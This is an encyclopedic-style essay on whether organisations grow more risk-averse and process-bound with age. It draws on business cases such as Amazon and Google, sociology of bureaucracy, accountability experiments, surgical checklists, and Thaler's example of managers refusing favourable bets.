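# Institutional risk aversion and the preference for process over results in ageing organisations

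## The claim that organisations grow cautious with age

Institutional risk aversion is an organisation's tendency to turn down uncertain projects that would, on average, serve its own goals. Many people who run, fund or advise organisations believe that it gets worse over time. They say a young organisation tries things quickly and judges them by results, meaning what it exists to produce, such as products, services or discoveries. An old one relies on process, meaning the rules, forms, reviews and approvals that work must pass through. People say this mostly about companies, but also about universities. If it is true of universities, a country that keeps most of its research in old ones is probably passing up good work without noticing.

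### The start-up that becomes a large company

The standard example is a software start-up. Ten people share a room, and anyone with an idea builds it that afternoon. The product sells, so the company hires more people. They need managers, who hold meetings to coordinate their teams. Then an update breaks something for a big customer, so the company requires sign-off from the security team, and a year later from the lawyers too. Each step is sensible on its own. But a new product now needs approval from six departments, while a small improvement to the old product needs it from one manager, so the company ships small improvements.

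For *The chrysalis effect* (strategy+business, 2016), the journalist Juliette Powell looked for real examples of this and found that most technology leaders would discuss it only off the record. John Stivoric, a co-founder of BodyMedia, spoke on the record. His team had made its name by building things that other people called impossible. The wearable-device maker Jawbone bought BodyMedia in 2013, reportedly for more than $100 million, and as the merged company grew, Stivoric told Powell, "we got less and less nimble in taking risks". Powell thinks this is common, and that growing start-ups shelve their breakthroughs and release feature updates instead. The usual explanation is that a few enthusiasts buy a new product at once, while the broad market takes years to follow. Powell accepts that, but argues that informal management also stops working once a company has more than a few hundred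 people.

Praveen Seshadri made the same complaint about Google much more heatedly. Google bought his start-up in early 2020, and three years later he left and published an essay about the experience. According to *Former Googler pulls back the curtain on a bureaucratic ‘maze’* (Mollman, 2023), he described a company where people see a risk in every changed line of code and every launch, and respond by adding another layer of review. One former employee's essay is weak evidence about a company of that size, and someone who has just come from a start-up would feel the contrast most.

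The claim carries more weight when a chief executive agrees with it. In the autumn of 2024 Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, asked staff to email examples of bureaucracy. In Amazon's annual shareholder letter the following spring, he said that almost 1,000 emails had come in and that the company had made over 375 changes in response. He argued that companies add managers as they grow, and that processes of little value accumulate with them. He distinguished these from process in general, which anything running at scale needs.

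Michael Gibbs, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, recommends that companies become more cautious as they grow. In a column for Chicago Booth, he recalls telling a room of entrepreneurs and venture capitalists that a company entering its growth stage has to become slower, duller, more conservative and more attached to procedure, and has to innovate less and "take fewer chances". The entrepreneurs were shocked, he writes, but the investors nodded. He argues that almost every habit that suits a small firm fails in a large one. A start-up hires people who can do a bit of everything because it can't afford a dozen specialists, and it takes big risks because it has to reach the market first. A large company needs specialised jobs, a hierarchy and written policies, and a founder who keeps running it like a start-up becomes a liability.

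There is fairly wide agreement about what happens as organisations age, and Gibbs and Seshadri could be describing the same company. There is much less agreement about whether anything has gone wrong.

### The argument in four premises

The claim bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately. Laid out, with "required approvals" meaning the number of people or bodies who must each say yes before a project can start, they are:

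1. Organisations add rules and required approvals as they age.
2. More rules and approvals lead organisations to reject more risky work.
3. Organisations reject more risky work than serves their own goals.
4. Universities resemble such organisations in the respects that matter.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that organisations grow more cautious with age. Premise 3 is needed to conclude that this caution does harm, and premise 4 to conclude anything about universities. Premise 4 is a substantive assumption, because a university has no shareholders and usually no founder within living memory.

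Gibbs accepts something close to premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3, at least for companies in their growth stage. Organisations could instead be too timid from the day they open. Premise 3 would then be true, but premise 1 would be irrelevant, and replacing old organisations with new ones would gain nothing.

Premise 2 is a claim about the rules and approvals that organisations typically add, and evidence could contradict it. It isn't true by definition, because rules can also encourage risk. One rule might reserve a tenth of the budget for long shots, and another might let any team leader run a cheap experiment without asking. An organisation that added both could become bolder.

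Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made most of the argument in the company's shareholder letter for 2015. He divided decisions into "one-way doors", which a company can't reverse and should take slowly, and "two-way doors", which it can reverse and which small groups can and should take quickly. As organisations get larger, he wrote, they tend to use the slow procedure for most decisions, including reversible ones, which leads to slowness, "unthoughtful risk aversion", too few experiments and less invention. This is almost the same as premises 1 to 3, except that Bezos wrote about organisations getting larger rather than older.

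### Age, size, success and founders

Practitioners often confuse an organisation's age with its size and the presence of a founder, seemingly without noticing. The consultancy Bain writes of a "chronic disease of maturing companies", then contrasts "young, founder-led companies" with the "large, slow incumbent" (an established firm). Age, size and the departure of a founder usually come together, along with past success, but each could produce caution in its own way.

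Problems can accumulate as an organisation ages. Seth Godin's blog post *Scale vs. Speed* (2022) gives technical debt as one reason why innovation slows, because the shortcuts programmers take to get an early version working make every later version harder to extend. Rules may accumulate in the same way if nobody removes them once the accidents that prompted them have been forgotten.

Size works through arithmetic. If everyone in a group of *n* people has to deal with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two people make one pair, and nine people make 36. Godin's point is that meetings and approvals multiply with the pairs, so coordination takes up a growing share of everyone's time. Nothing in the formula depends on how old the organisation is. (Real companies blunt the effect with hierarchy, which spares most pairs from ever having to talk, at the price of more managers.)

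Success gives people something to protect. *Growing Pains*, by SVPG, a firm that advises technology companies, observes that much of a grown company concentrates on keeping what it has. Success can also pay for waste. In Seshadri's explanation of Google, advertising brought in so much money for so long that it hid "all other sins". On that view, a company of Google's age and headcount but with thin profits could not have afforded so many layers of review.

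The departure of founders is the hardest of the four to interpret. A founder can often overrule a procedure when a hired manager would not dare to, so caution might well rise when the founder leaves. But the causation also runs the other way. Gibbs notes that investors often replace a founder because they want someone who can manage a more structured company. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down as chief executive in 2008 partly because the company needed to scale up, and his successor had led a team of 3,000 at Yahoo. If boards choose new leaders for their experience with structure, more structure will follow the founder's exit even if the exit did not cause it.

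Amazon shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of age. It started selling books in 1995, and had 30,000 employees in 2010 and more than 230,000 when Bezos wrote the 2015 letter, by which time its annual sales had reached $100 billion. Jassy took over from Bezos in 2021, as TechSpot notes. By the time Jassy read those thousand emails about bureaucracy, the company was older, bigger and richer, and its founder no longer ran it. Amazon's history alone can't show which of these changes was responsible for the bureaucracy. It doesn't show a simple decline either. Bezos reported in the same letter that Amazon's cloud-computing business had announced 722 significant new features and services in 2015, 40% more than the year before, though a count of features doesn't distinguish breakthroughs from the small updates that the critics complain about.

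Suppose a map publisher is 140 years old and employs 12 people, while a food-delivery company is four years old and employs 8,000. If caution is an age effect, meaning that it changes because an organisation gets older, the publisher should be more cautious. If it is a size effect, the delivery company should be, because its staff form about 32 million pairs and the publisher's form 66. Comparing only start-ups with old giants can't separate the two effects, because the older organisations are also the larger ones.

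Size and age also call for different remedies. If size is the cause, the delivery company can divide itself into small teams that make their own decisions, as Bezos describes Amazon's cloud business doing, and the publisher doesn't need to change. If age is the cause, dividing an old company achieves little, because its staff carry the old rules and habits into the new teams. It would have to remove the old rules, or close and let someone else start again. Comparing one such pair still wouldn't show which is the cause. If the delivery company is losing money under its founder while the publisher lives comfortably off a famous atlas, success or the founder's presence could also explain a difference in caution.

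### Two ways to be wrong about a project

Premise 3 is that organisations reject too many projects, which can only be judged against a standard. Anyone deciding on uncertain projects can approve one that turns out bad (a false acceptance) or turn down one that would have been good (a false rejection).

Suppose a research fund receives 100 proposals that cost £1 million each. Ten of them would succeed and 90 would fail, and the board can only guess which are which. A strict board approves eight:

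| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Board approves | 5 (correct) | 3 (false acceptances) |
| Board rejects | 5 (false rejections) | 87 (correct) |

This board looks good because five of its eight projects work. Suppose a lenient board approves 40 of the same proposals, including nine of the ten good ones. It makes only one false rejection but 31 false acceptances, so more than three quarters of the projects it funds fail.

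Which board does better depends on what a success is worth. If each success returns £20 million, the strict board spends £8 million and gets back £100 million, a gain of £92 million, while the lenient board spends £40 million and gets back £180 million, a gain of £140 million. But if each success returns only £3 million, the strict board gains £7 million and the lenient one loses £13 million. The two boards gain the same amount when a success returns £8 million. Below that figure the strict board is right to be cautious, but above it the same board, with the same rules and success rate, rejects work that it would have done better to fund. It rejects the same number of proposals in both situations, so evidence that old organisations reject more is not by itself evidence for premise 3.

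Bezos believes that business lies well above the line. In his 2015 letter, he argues that a one-in-ten chance of a hundredfold payoff is worth taking every time. Such a bet loses nine times out of ten but returns ten times the stake on average. He contrasts business with baseball, where a swing can score at most four runs, while a single swing in business can occasionally score a thousand. With payoffs like these, a false rejection is a far worse mistake than a false acceptance. A hospital pharmacy or a payroll department has very different payoffs, and the strict board's habits look much better there.

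In a footnote to the same letter, Bezos writes that companies that habitually rush their irreversible decisions fail before they get large, so there is some survivorship bias in what anyone observes. This bias could also affect the claim about age. If reckless organisations fail young, the old ones will be more cautious than the average start-up, even if no organisation ever changed its habits. Comparing today's start-ups with today's old companies therefore can't establish premise 1 or premise 2, which require evidence that follows the same organisations over time.

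### Why the question came up in AI safety

The argument reached universities partly through AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of the early work was done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent non-profit, but much of the rest depended on universities. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 to 2024, Cambridge gained its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley a few years later. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) blamed the Oxford institute's closure on the host faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions, while the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) also reported the university's view that the institute was the difficult partner. By then the field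 had largely moved out of universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies and non-profits now do a growing share of safety research because they have more money and can move faster. Researchers who expect AI to transform the world within a few years care a great deal about speed, and they see a slow host as a plain case of premise 3. The same article argues that the field also lost something by leaving, since peer review and formal credentials slow research down but expose it to outside criticism and earn it public trust.

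## Valuing process over results

Rules can lead an organisation to turn down good work only if people treat them as final. Some organisations drop a procedure once it stops helping, while others follow it regardless of the results. Outsiders can count an organisation's forms more easily than they can tell which of these it does.

### What the preference is

An organisation can have many procedures without preferring them to results. James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), compared a McDonald's restaurant with the motor vehicle registry in Watertown, Massachusetts. At the registry, a simple transaction could take 45 minutes, and people often reached the window only to learn that they had joined the wrong queue. Service at McDonald's was fast and polite, yet the restaurant had many more rules. Its 600-page manual fixed the thickness of a french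 fry at nine thirty-seconds of an inch and required grill workers to flip the third row of burgers first. The difference was in the managers' incentives. A McDonald's manager could estimate how much money faster service would bring in, while the registry's manager had nothing to gain from it and no customers to lose.

An organisation values process over results when it follows a procedure, or judges people by whether they followed it, despite good evidence that a different procedure, or none, would serve its goals better.

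A single case does little to show that an organisation values process over results, so the evidence has to concern the procedure in general. Suppose an airline disciplines a pilot who skipped a checklist, although the flight landed safely. The airline may still care only about results, since pilots who skip checks will presumably crash more often. It would be valuing process over results if it kept a check that its own accident records had shown to be useless. A practical test is to ask what would make the organisation change the rule. McDonald's would change a rule if sales fell, while some organisations would do so only if an auditor made a new demand.

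This preference is also separate from institutional risk aversion. A research fund might have a rule that a tenth of its money goes to risky projects, and keep following it for decades after those projects have stopped producing results. Such a fund values process over results, but it isn't risk-averse.

### How a rule becomes an end in itself

The classic explanation is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Merton argued that a large office works only if its officials behave predictably, which means following rules reliably. Officials who weighed up each rule before obeying it would not be reliable enough. They have to feel that obeying is right, and the organisation encourages that feeling. Merton thought it encourages somewhat more of this feeling than the work strictly requires,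 much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load.

Officials who feel too strongly about the rules gradually give them the loyalty they once gave to the organisation's aims. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which following a rule changes from a means to an end. Officials then apply the rule to situations its writers never imagined, and the habits that make the office efficient in ordinary cases make it fail in unusual ones. They seldom notice, because they no longer think of the rule as something that could work well or badly.

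Merton added that careers strengthen the effect. Promotion by seniority and a pension reward officials who conform, and make them timid. But he thought self-interest alone was too simple an explanation. Officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes to it that others impose.

Merton's best-known example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, though he had travelled on an American ship and lived at an American base. The example is weaker than Merton made it look. The naturalisation bureau said it had no authority to treat the base as American soil, because that would intrude on international questions. Exceeding its authority to help one applicant would have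 been a bigger mistake than ruling against him.

Merton measured nothing and ended with a list of questions for other researchers. His mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't depend much on age. Feelings about rules take time to form, so a very young organisation may avoid valuing process over results for a while. After that, the effect depends on how hard the organisation trains people to obey, and a new army could train its recruits that hard in the first year of its existence.

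### When nobody can see the results

Wilson's explanation relies less on feelings. He sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs (what their staff do all day) and whether they can observe outcomes (what difference the work makes to the world).

| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying pensions |
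| Procedural | Yes | No | Inspecting workplaces for safety |
| Craft | No | Yes | Investigating crimes |
| Coping | No | No | Teaching, police patrol |

Managers in a craft agency can judge staff by their results and otherwise leave them alone. Managers in a procedural agency can't judge results, so they watch how the work is done. Wilson's clearest example is an army, which switches between the two types regardless of its age. In peacetime nobody can tell whether its training would win a war, so officers closely supervise drill, paperwork and equipment. Once it is fighting, the outcomes are obvious but officers can no longer watch everyone, so they have to give soldiers more freedom.

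The categories are rough, and Wilson warned readers to use them with caution. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied them to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development and found all four types inside it. Paying income support to older people was production work, policy advice was procedural, helping people into jobs was a craft, and child protection was coping. Even within income support, preventing fraud needed more discretion than making payments. Any claim that a whole organisation "can't see its results" is therefore probably too broad.

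Basic research, which seeks understanding rather than a particular use, comes close to the coping type for years at a time. Managers can't see someone think, and the outcome may arrive decades later. In 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock found an unknown bacterium in a hot spring at Yellowstone. About twenty years later, a heat-resistant enzyme from that species made it practical to copy DNA in ordinary laboratories. A funder who reviewed Brock's work in 1970 could have counted his papers and checked his accounts, but could not have seen the main result.

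Even when outcomes are known, they are weak evidence of any one person's judgement if most projects fail. Suppose one programme manager picks projects with a 10% chance of success and another picks projects with a 5% chance. If each backs five projects, there is a 59% chance that the better manager has no successes at all. The better manager finishes ahead only about a third of the time, ties slightly more than half the time, and loses about one time in seven. A ranking based on these results would mostly reflect luck. Results would be a better guide for two clerks who each process thousands of payments, because their error rates would soon show who was better. The case for judging people by process is therefore strongest where the work is risky and unusual, but this is also where a standard procedure is least likely to suit the work.

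When results are hard to measure, an organisation still has some alternatives to judging process. It can have other experts judge the quality of the work, or choose people carefully and then trust them. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, used the word "clan" for a group whose members share goals and traditions so thoroughly that nobody has to measure their performance closely. Managers can also look harder for results, some of which go unseen mainly because nobody has looked. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (1993), Wilson complained that attempts to measure policing almost always end up measuring process, such as response times and arrest rates, which may have nothing to do with public order. He suggested visiting particular neighbourhoods before and after the police act and counting things like drug dealers and people sleeping on benches. This is laborious,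 and he expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to do it.

Researchers have tested Wilson's scheme only in part. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (Resh and Cho, 2019) classified more than 20,000 objectives that American federal agencies stated between 2000 and 2012, according to whether success depended on the agency's own work or on things outside its control. It found that politicising an agency's leadership reduced performance where outcomes were observable, as Wilson had predicted. This supports his categories, but it doesn't test whether agencies that can't see their outcomes become more attached to procedure.

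### Procedures kept for the audience

Outsiders such as voters, funders and regulators also have trouble judging an organisation when they cannot see its results. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help the work. A personnel department or a formal plan gives an organisation legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as properly run. Legitimacy brings in money and protects the organisation from blame. Because such procedures might interfere with the real work, people often keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling. Schools, for example, carefully check that teachers hold the right certificates but rarely inspect what happens in the classroom.

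*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a similar pressure in intelligence work. Politicians ask agencies to predict events that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed threats. Tetlock and Mellers argue that this rewards "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". An agency can reorganise to show that it has responded to criticism, even if it can't avoid being wrong again.

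Whether a procedure supports premise 2 depends on whether it works as Merton describes or as Meyer and Rowan do. Merton's official believes in the rule and lets it decide the case, so the rule can block a good project. When a procedure is decoupled, as in Meyer and Rowan's account, people fill in the form and then do what they would have done anyway. That wastes time but doesn't make the organisation reject more risky work, so it doesn't support premise 2. Both kinds of procedure produce forms, so a critic can't tell them apart by counting forms.

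In Amazon's 2016 shareholder letter, Jeff Bezos described how managers start to use the process as a proxy for the result and stop looking at outcomes as long as they are following the process correctly. He had heard junior leaders defend a bad outcome by saying they had followed the process, where a more experienced leader would have taken the outcome as a reason to improve the process. He suggested asking, "do we own the process or does the process own us?" He wanted people to continue to use processes but keep checking them against what customers got, which Amazon can do within days but a physics department can't do that quickly.

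### Experiments on judging people by process or by outcome

Psychologists have studied the choice between process accountability, where people have to justify how they went about a task, and outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out.

Most early experiments favoured process. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which people who were answerable for outcomes stuck with failing investments, thought in less complex ways and made worse decisions. But nearly all of these studies used single laboratory sessions, with tasks such as guessing other people's attitudes. The experimenters knew the right answers and the best way to reach them. In that setting, good method fairly reliably brings good results, and people have no time to learn from their mistakes.

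Chang and colleagues wanted a less predictable task. They used the fourth year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from August 2014 to June 2015. More than a thousand volunteers could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

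- A control group answered to nobody.
- The process group answered for how well they followed a set of guidelines, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before.
- The outcome group received training in the same guidelines, but answered only for accuracy.
- A hybrid group answered for both.

Taken together, the accountable groups forecast better than the control group. The outcome and hybrid groups were both more accurate than the process group, and the outcome group's lead grew over the ten months. But the process group was better at sharing what it knew. Other forecasters became more accurate when they read its explanations, presumably because people who have to defend their reasoning take more trouble to make it clear.

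The outcome group and the process group both had the guidelines, but their members had to answer for different things. The study therefore separates having a procedure from being judged by it, and suggests that being judged by it reduces accuracy. This finding applies less well to research. Every question in the study had a definite answer within ten months, while someone studying hot-spring bacteria may wait twenty years for one. The process in the study was also mild, since Chang and colleagues deliberately left forecasters room to use their own judgement. They accepted that a critic could always blame the particular guidelines.

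The finding may not extend to other tasks that involve luck, either. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reported that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes harmed it. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) found that, in a laboratory task, process accountability led people to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far. Which mistake is worse depends on the payoffs, as it did for the strict and lenient funding boards.

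### Process management and patents

The best-known evidence that process crowds out new ideas in firms is Mary Benner and Michael Tushman's *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002). They followed companies in the photography and paint industries from 1980 to 1999, and measured process management by counting each firm's certifications under ISO 9000. This international standard requires a company to write down its procedures and follow them, and an outside body checks that it does.

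They measured innovation by how far each patent built on knowledge the firm had used in its earlier patents. A patent that drew mostly on familiar knowledge counted as exploitation, meaning the improvement or use of what is already known. One that drew on knowledge new to the firm counted as exploration, the search for new possibilities.

As photography firms gained certifications, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on new knowledge, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Even patents that drew up to about 40% on the firm's existing knowledge declined, while those that drew on it for 80% or more increased. Paint firms showed the same pattern, though more weakly. The effect did little harm in paint, where firms mostly wanted to cut costs and solvents, but it could have been disastrous in photography, which was moving from film to digital.

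Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, looked for that harm in photography firms over a decade of the shift to digital technology. It found that firms with more process management responded less to the shift. This is closer to evidence for premise 3, because a film company that misses digital photography is clearly failing by its own standards.

Both studies track the same firms over time, unlike the comparison of today's start-ups with today's large firms. But certification wasn't randomly assigned. A firm might have sought it because it had already decided to focus on getting more out of its existing products, and would have explored less anyway. Patents on unfamiliar knowledge also aren't necessarily valuable. And the studies show what happened as firms adopted process management, which young firms can also do.

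Benner had managed processes at Honeywell before becoming an academic. She and Tushman recommended that companies keep using process management in areas such as manufacturing, but keep it out of the units that look for new products. She warned that it spreads. A company might apply it to patenting, aim to raise the number of patents, and end up with more patents that are each less important than before.

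### When process improves results

Judging decisions by their results is seriously flawed because results depend partly on luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed how badly people allow for this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They described medical decisions to volunteers, including a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life. Volunteers rated the doctor's decision as worse when they read that the patient had died than when they read that he had lived, though the doctor had known the same things in both versions. An organisation that punishes bad outcomes will punish some good decisions, and its staff will learn to avoid any decision that could end badly. Judging the process instead can protect people who take sensible risks.

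Good procedures also save lives. Pilots began to rely on checklists after 1935, when a prototype of the Boeing B-17 bomber crashed because its crew had left the controls locked. In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off from Detroit and killed 156 people. Investigators found that the crew hadn't used the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them to extend the flaps.

Surgery has better data. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist at hospitals in eight cities around the world for *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed. When Ontario required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, the death rate barely changed. David Urbach and colleagues (2014)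 compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals and found that it went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) was much more encouraging, as complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

Nobody has fully explained the difference. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, so there was less to gain. But its hospitals also reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, and such reports don't show whether a team talked through each item or a nurse ticked the boxes alone. If nurses were ticking the boxes alone, then within months of its introduction the checklist had become the sort of proxy that Bezos described.

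Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, offered a way to tell helpful rules from harmful ones. Enabling rules help people master their work, while coercive rules force effort and obedience out of them. Adler and Borys borrowed the distinction from the design of machines. A well-designed photocopier shows the user what has gone wrong and how to fix it, but a "foolproof" one hides its workings and displays a number to call. Likewise, an enabling rule comes with its reasons and shows people how their task fits into the whole. They can depart from it when the situation calls for that, and can help improve it. At a car plant that Toyota and General Motors ran together in California, the work was highly standardised, but teams of workers timed their own jobs, wrote the standard instructions for them and could change those instructions.

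This helps with premise 2, because it suggests that the kind of rule may matter more than the number of rules. But enabling rules are still hard to keep. Adler and Borys thought that several forces push managers towards coercion, and a rule that helped the people who wrote it can feel coercive to those who arrive later and never learn the reasons for it.

### Testing the definition on three procedures

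A surgical checklist is meant to reduce deaths and complications, which hospitals can count. A hospital that insists on the checklist every time, even for a surgeon who finds it insulting, may be acting entirely for the sake of results. If complications didn't fall, it could watch some operations to find out whether teams were really using the list, and then rewrite or drop it. A hospital that instead kept publishing its 99% completion rate and looked no further would meet the definition of preferring process over results.

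A researcher might spend two days a year writing a grant report that the funder's staff file without reading. The funder could find out whether the reports help by checking whether any had ever changed a decision, or by excusing half of its grant-holders for three years and comparing the results. If it keeps requiring reports after learning that they do nothing, it values process over results. But reports might deter fraud if auditors read a few at random. Or a government ministry might insist on them before it renews the funder's budget. In that case the funder has a good reason to collect them, and the ministry is the one that prefers process.

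Ethics review is the hardest of these to classify because its goal, protecting research participants, is itself a result, even if it isn't a discovery. A committee that delays a risky drug trial for three months may be doing its job well. Evidence that the delay protects nobody would count against the committee, but there is little evidence either way. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American ethics committees and found plenty about how committees work and how much they differ, but hardly anything on whether they protect participants.

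Checklists and ethics review have come into conflict. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) had intensive-care units follow five simple steps when inserting a tube into a large vein, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin. Over about 18 months, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use. In 2007 the federal office that oversees research ethics ruled that the project was research on human subjects and should have gone through a full ethics review. In early 2008 it announced that the hospitals could go on using the checklist. The office had a reason for a broad rule, since researchers allowed to judge whether their own work is harmless will sometimes be wrong. But it treated a reminder to wash hands much like an experimental drug, and it changed course only after public criticism, although the infection figures had been in print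 for a year.

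## Institutional risk aversion and the incentives behind it

The research-ethics office in the Michigan case risked little by being strict. If the hospitals had stopped using the checklist, nobody could have named the patients who caught infections as a result, but an unreviewed study that harmed people would have caused a scandal. Officials in that position may turn down good work even if they care little about procedure for its own sake.

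### What risk aversion means for an organisation

Economists define risk aversion through gambles. An even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million has an expected value, or average result over many tries, of $500,000 (half of $2 million minus half of $1 million). The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person would consider equally good. For a risk-neutral person, that is also $500,000. Someone who would swap the gamble for a sure $100,000 is risk-averse, and gives up $400,000 in expected value to avoid the uncertainty. Someone who would turn down the gamble even when the alternative is nothing has a certainty equivalent below zero.

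A person can take a long shot without being a risk-seeker. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) point out in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* that a risk-neutral person would pay $1,000 for a 20% chance of $10,000, which is worth $2,000 on average.

Institutional risk aversion is an organisation's tendency to turn down uncertain projects that would, on average, serve its own goals. Gains and losses needn't be financial; a charity can count them in patients treated. The term describes a pattern of decisions because an organisation has no single mind whose feelings about risk could be measured. Since the definition doesn't depend on motive, an organisation can be risk-averse even if every person in it is risk-neutral. The caution may or may not be a mistake, since there can be good reasons to refuse a project that is favourable on average.

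People refuse favourable projects for several reasons that look the same from outside. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Its effect depends on what people count as a loss. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes people as risk-averse when choosing between gains and risk-seeking when choosing between losses, so the same manager may refuse a gamble in a good year and accept it in a bad one.

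Disliking unknown odds is different from disliking risk. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. A manager with this preference might bet on a fair coin but refuse a research project because nobody can state its chances. Another manager might take either bet if nobody would find out who had made the decision. That manager is worried about reputation, so better statistics would not help.

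### The 23 managers

The economist Richard Thaler once taught a group of executives from a publishing company, each of whom ran a magazine or newspaper. He asked whether they would make an investment for their own division that had an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes. The chief executive, when asked, said he wanted all of them to invest.

Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation* retells the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving* with 23 executives. Thaler said 22 when he told it in Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017). The difference hardly matters, but the usual figures are based on 23 executives.

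If *k* of the 23 projects succeed, the company's net gain in millions of dollars is 2*k* − (23 − *k*) = 3*k* − 23, so it loses money overall only if seven or fewer succeed. Each project has an even chance of success, which makes 8,388,608 combinations of results equally likely. Seven or fewer projects succeed in 390,656 of them, so the chance of an overall loss is 4.7%. With 22 managers, that chance would be 6.7% and the expected gain would be $11 million.

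| Projects accepted | Expected gain | Most the company could lose | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $3 million | 12.5% |
| 23 | $11.5 million | $23 million | 4.7% |

The managers' caution would therefore cost the company $10 million on average and make it more likely to lose money. Their caution would protect the company against a very large loss, but the chance of losing the full $23 million is about one in eight million.

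This assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for 23 publications that sell advertising in the same economy. Suppose each project has a 70% chance of success in a good year for advertising and a 30% chance in a bad one, and that good and bad years are equally likely. Each project still has a 50% chance of success overall and the expected gain is still $11.5 million, but the chance of an overall loss rises to about 31%. A chief executive might well still take all 23, but the decision would no longer be easy.

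### Judging projects one at a time

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the managers' mistake in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), more than 20 years before Thaler's book. They argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and isolate it from the other gambles they will face, so they fail to notice that gains on some will offset losses on others. This habit is now usually called narrow framing. A manager who asks "do I want to risk a million dollars on this?" is framing the choice narrowly, while the chief executive in Thaler's story was asking about the whole set of gambles.

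In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson reported offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused one bet but said he would take a hundred. A hundred bets would gain $5,000 on average, with about one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall. Samuelson thought the colleague was being inconsistent. He proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to should also refuse the series.

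Samuelson had a point, because adding bets does add risk. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is $1.5 million for one of Thaler's projects and about $7.2 million for 23. But the expected gain grows much faster, from $0.5 million to $11.5 million. Matthew Rabin also showed in 2000 that refusing a single bet can have strange implications. Under standard economic theory, someone who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Almost nobody is that cautious. Accepting the single bet is therefore a more sensible way to resolve the inconsistency, at least for anyone who can afford to lose it and expects other bets to follow.

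Some narrow framing comes from misjudging the odds. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler offered undergraduates a real series of 150 small gambles that would earn $6 on average, with one chance in 300 of losing money. According to Rabin and Bazerman, only 49% accepted, and participants put the chance of losing at about one in four. When the experimenters showed them a picture of the likely results, 90% accepted. A company could correct this mistake cheaply by showing managers the combined figures, but that would not help managers who already understand the odds and are worried about their jobs.

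### Careers and blame

When Thaler asked one of the publishing managers why he had refused, the manager said that success might bring him a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, while failure could get him fired. In Enterprise Garage's retelling, the bonus was at most three months' salary. If losing the job would cost him a year's salary, he would need an 80% chance of success to break even. Even a risk-neutral manager would refuse the project on those terms, though the company would gain $500,000 on average. Thaler blames the boss who set the terms and calls this a "dumb principal" problem.

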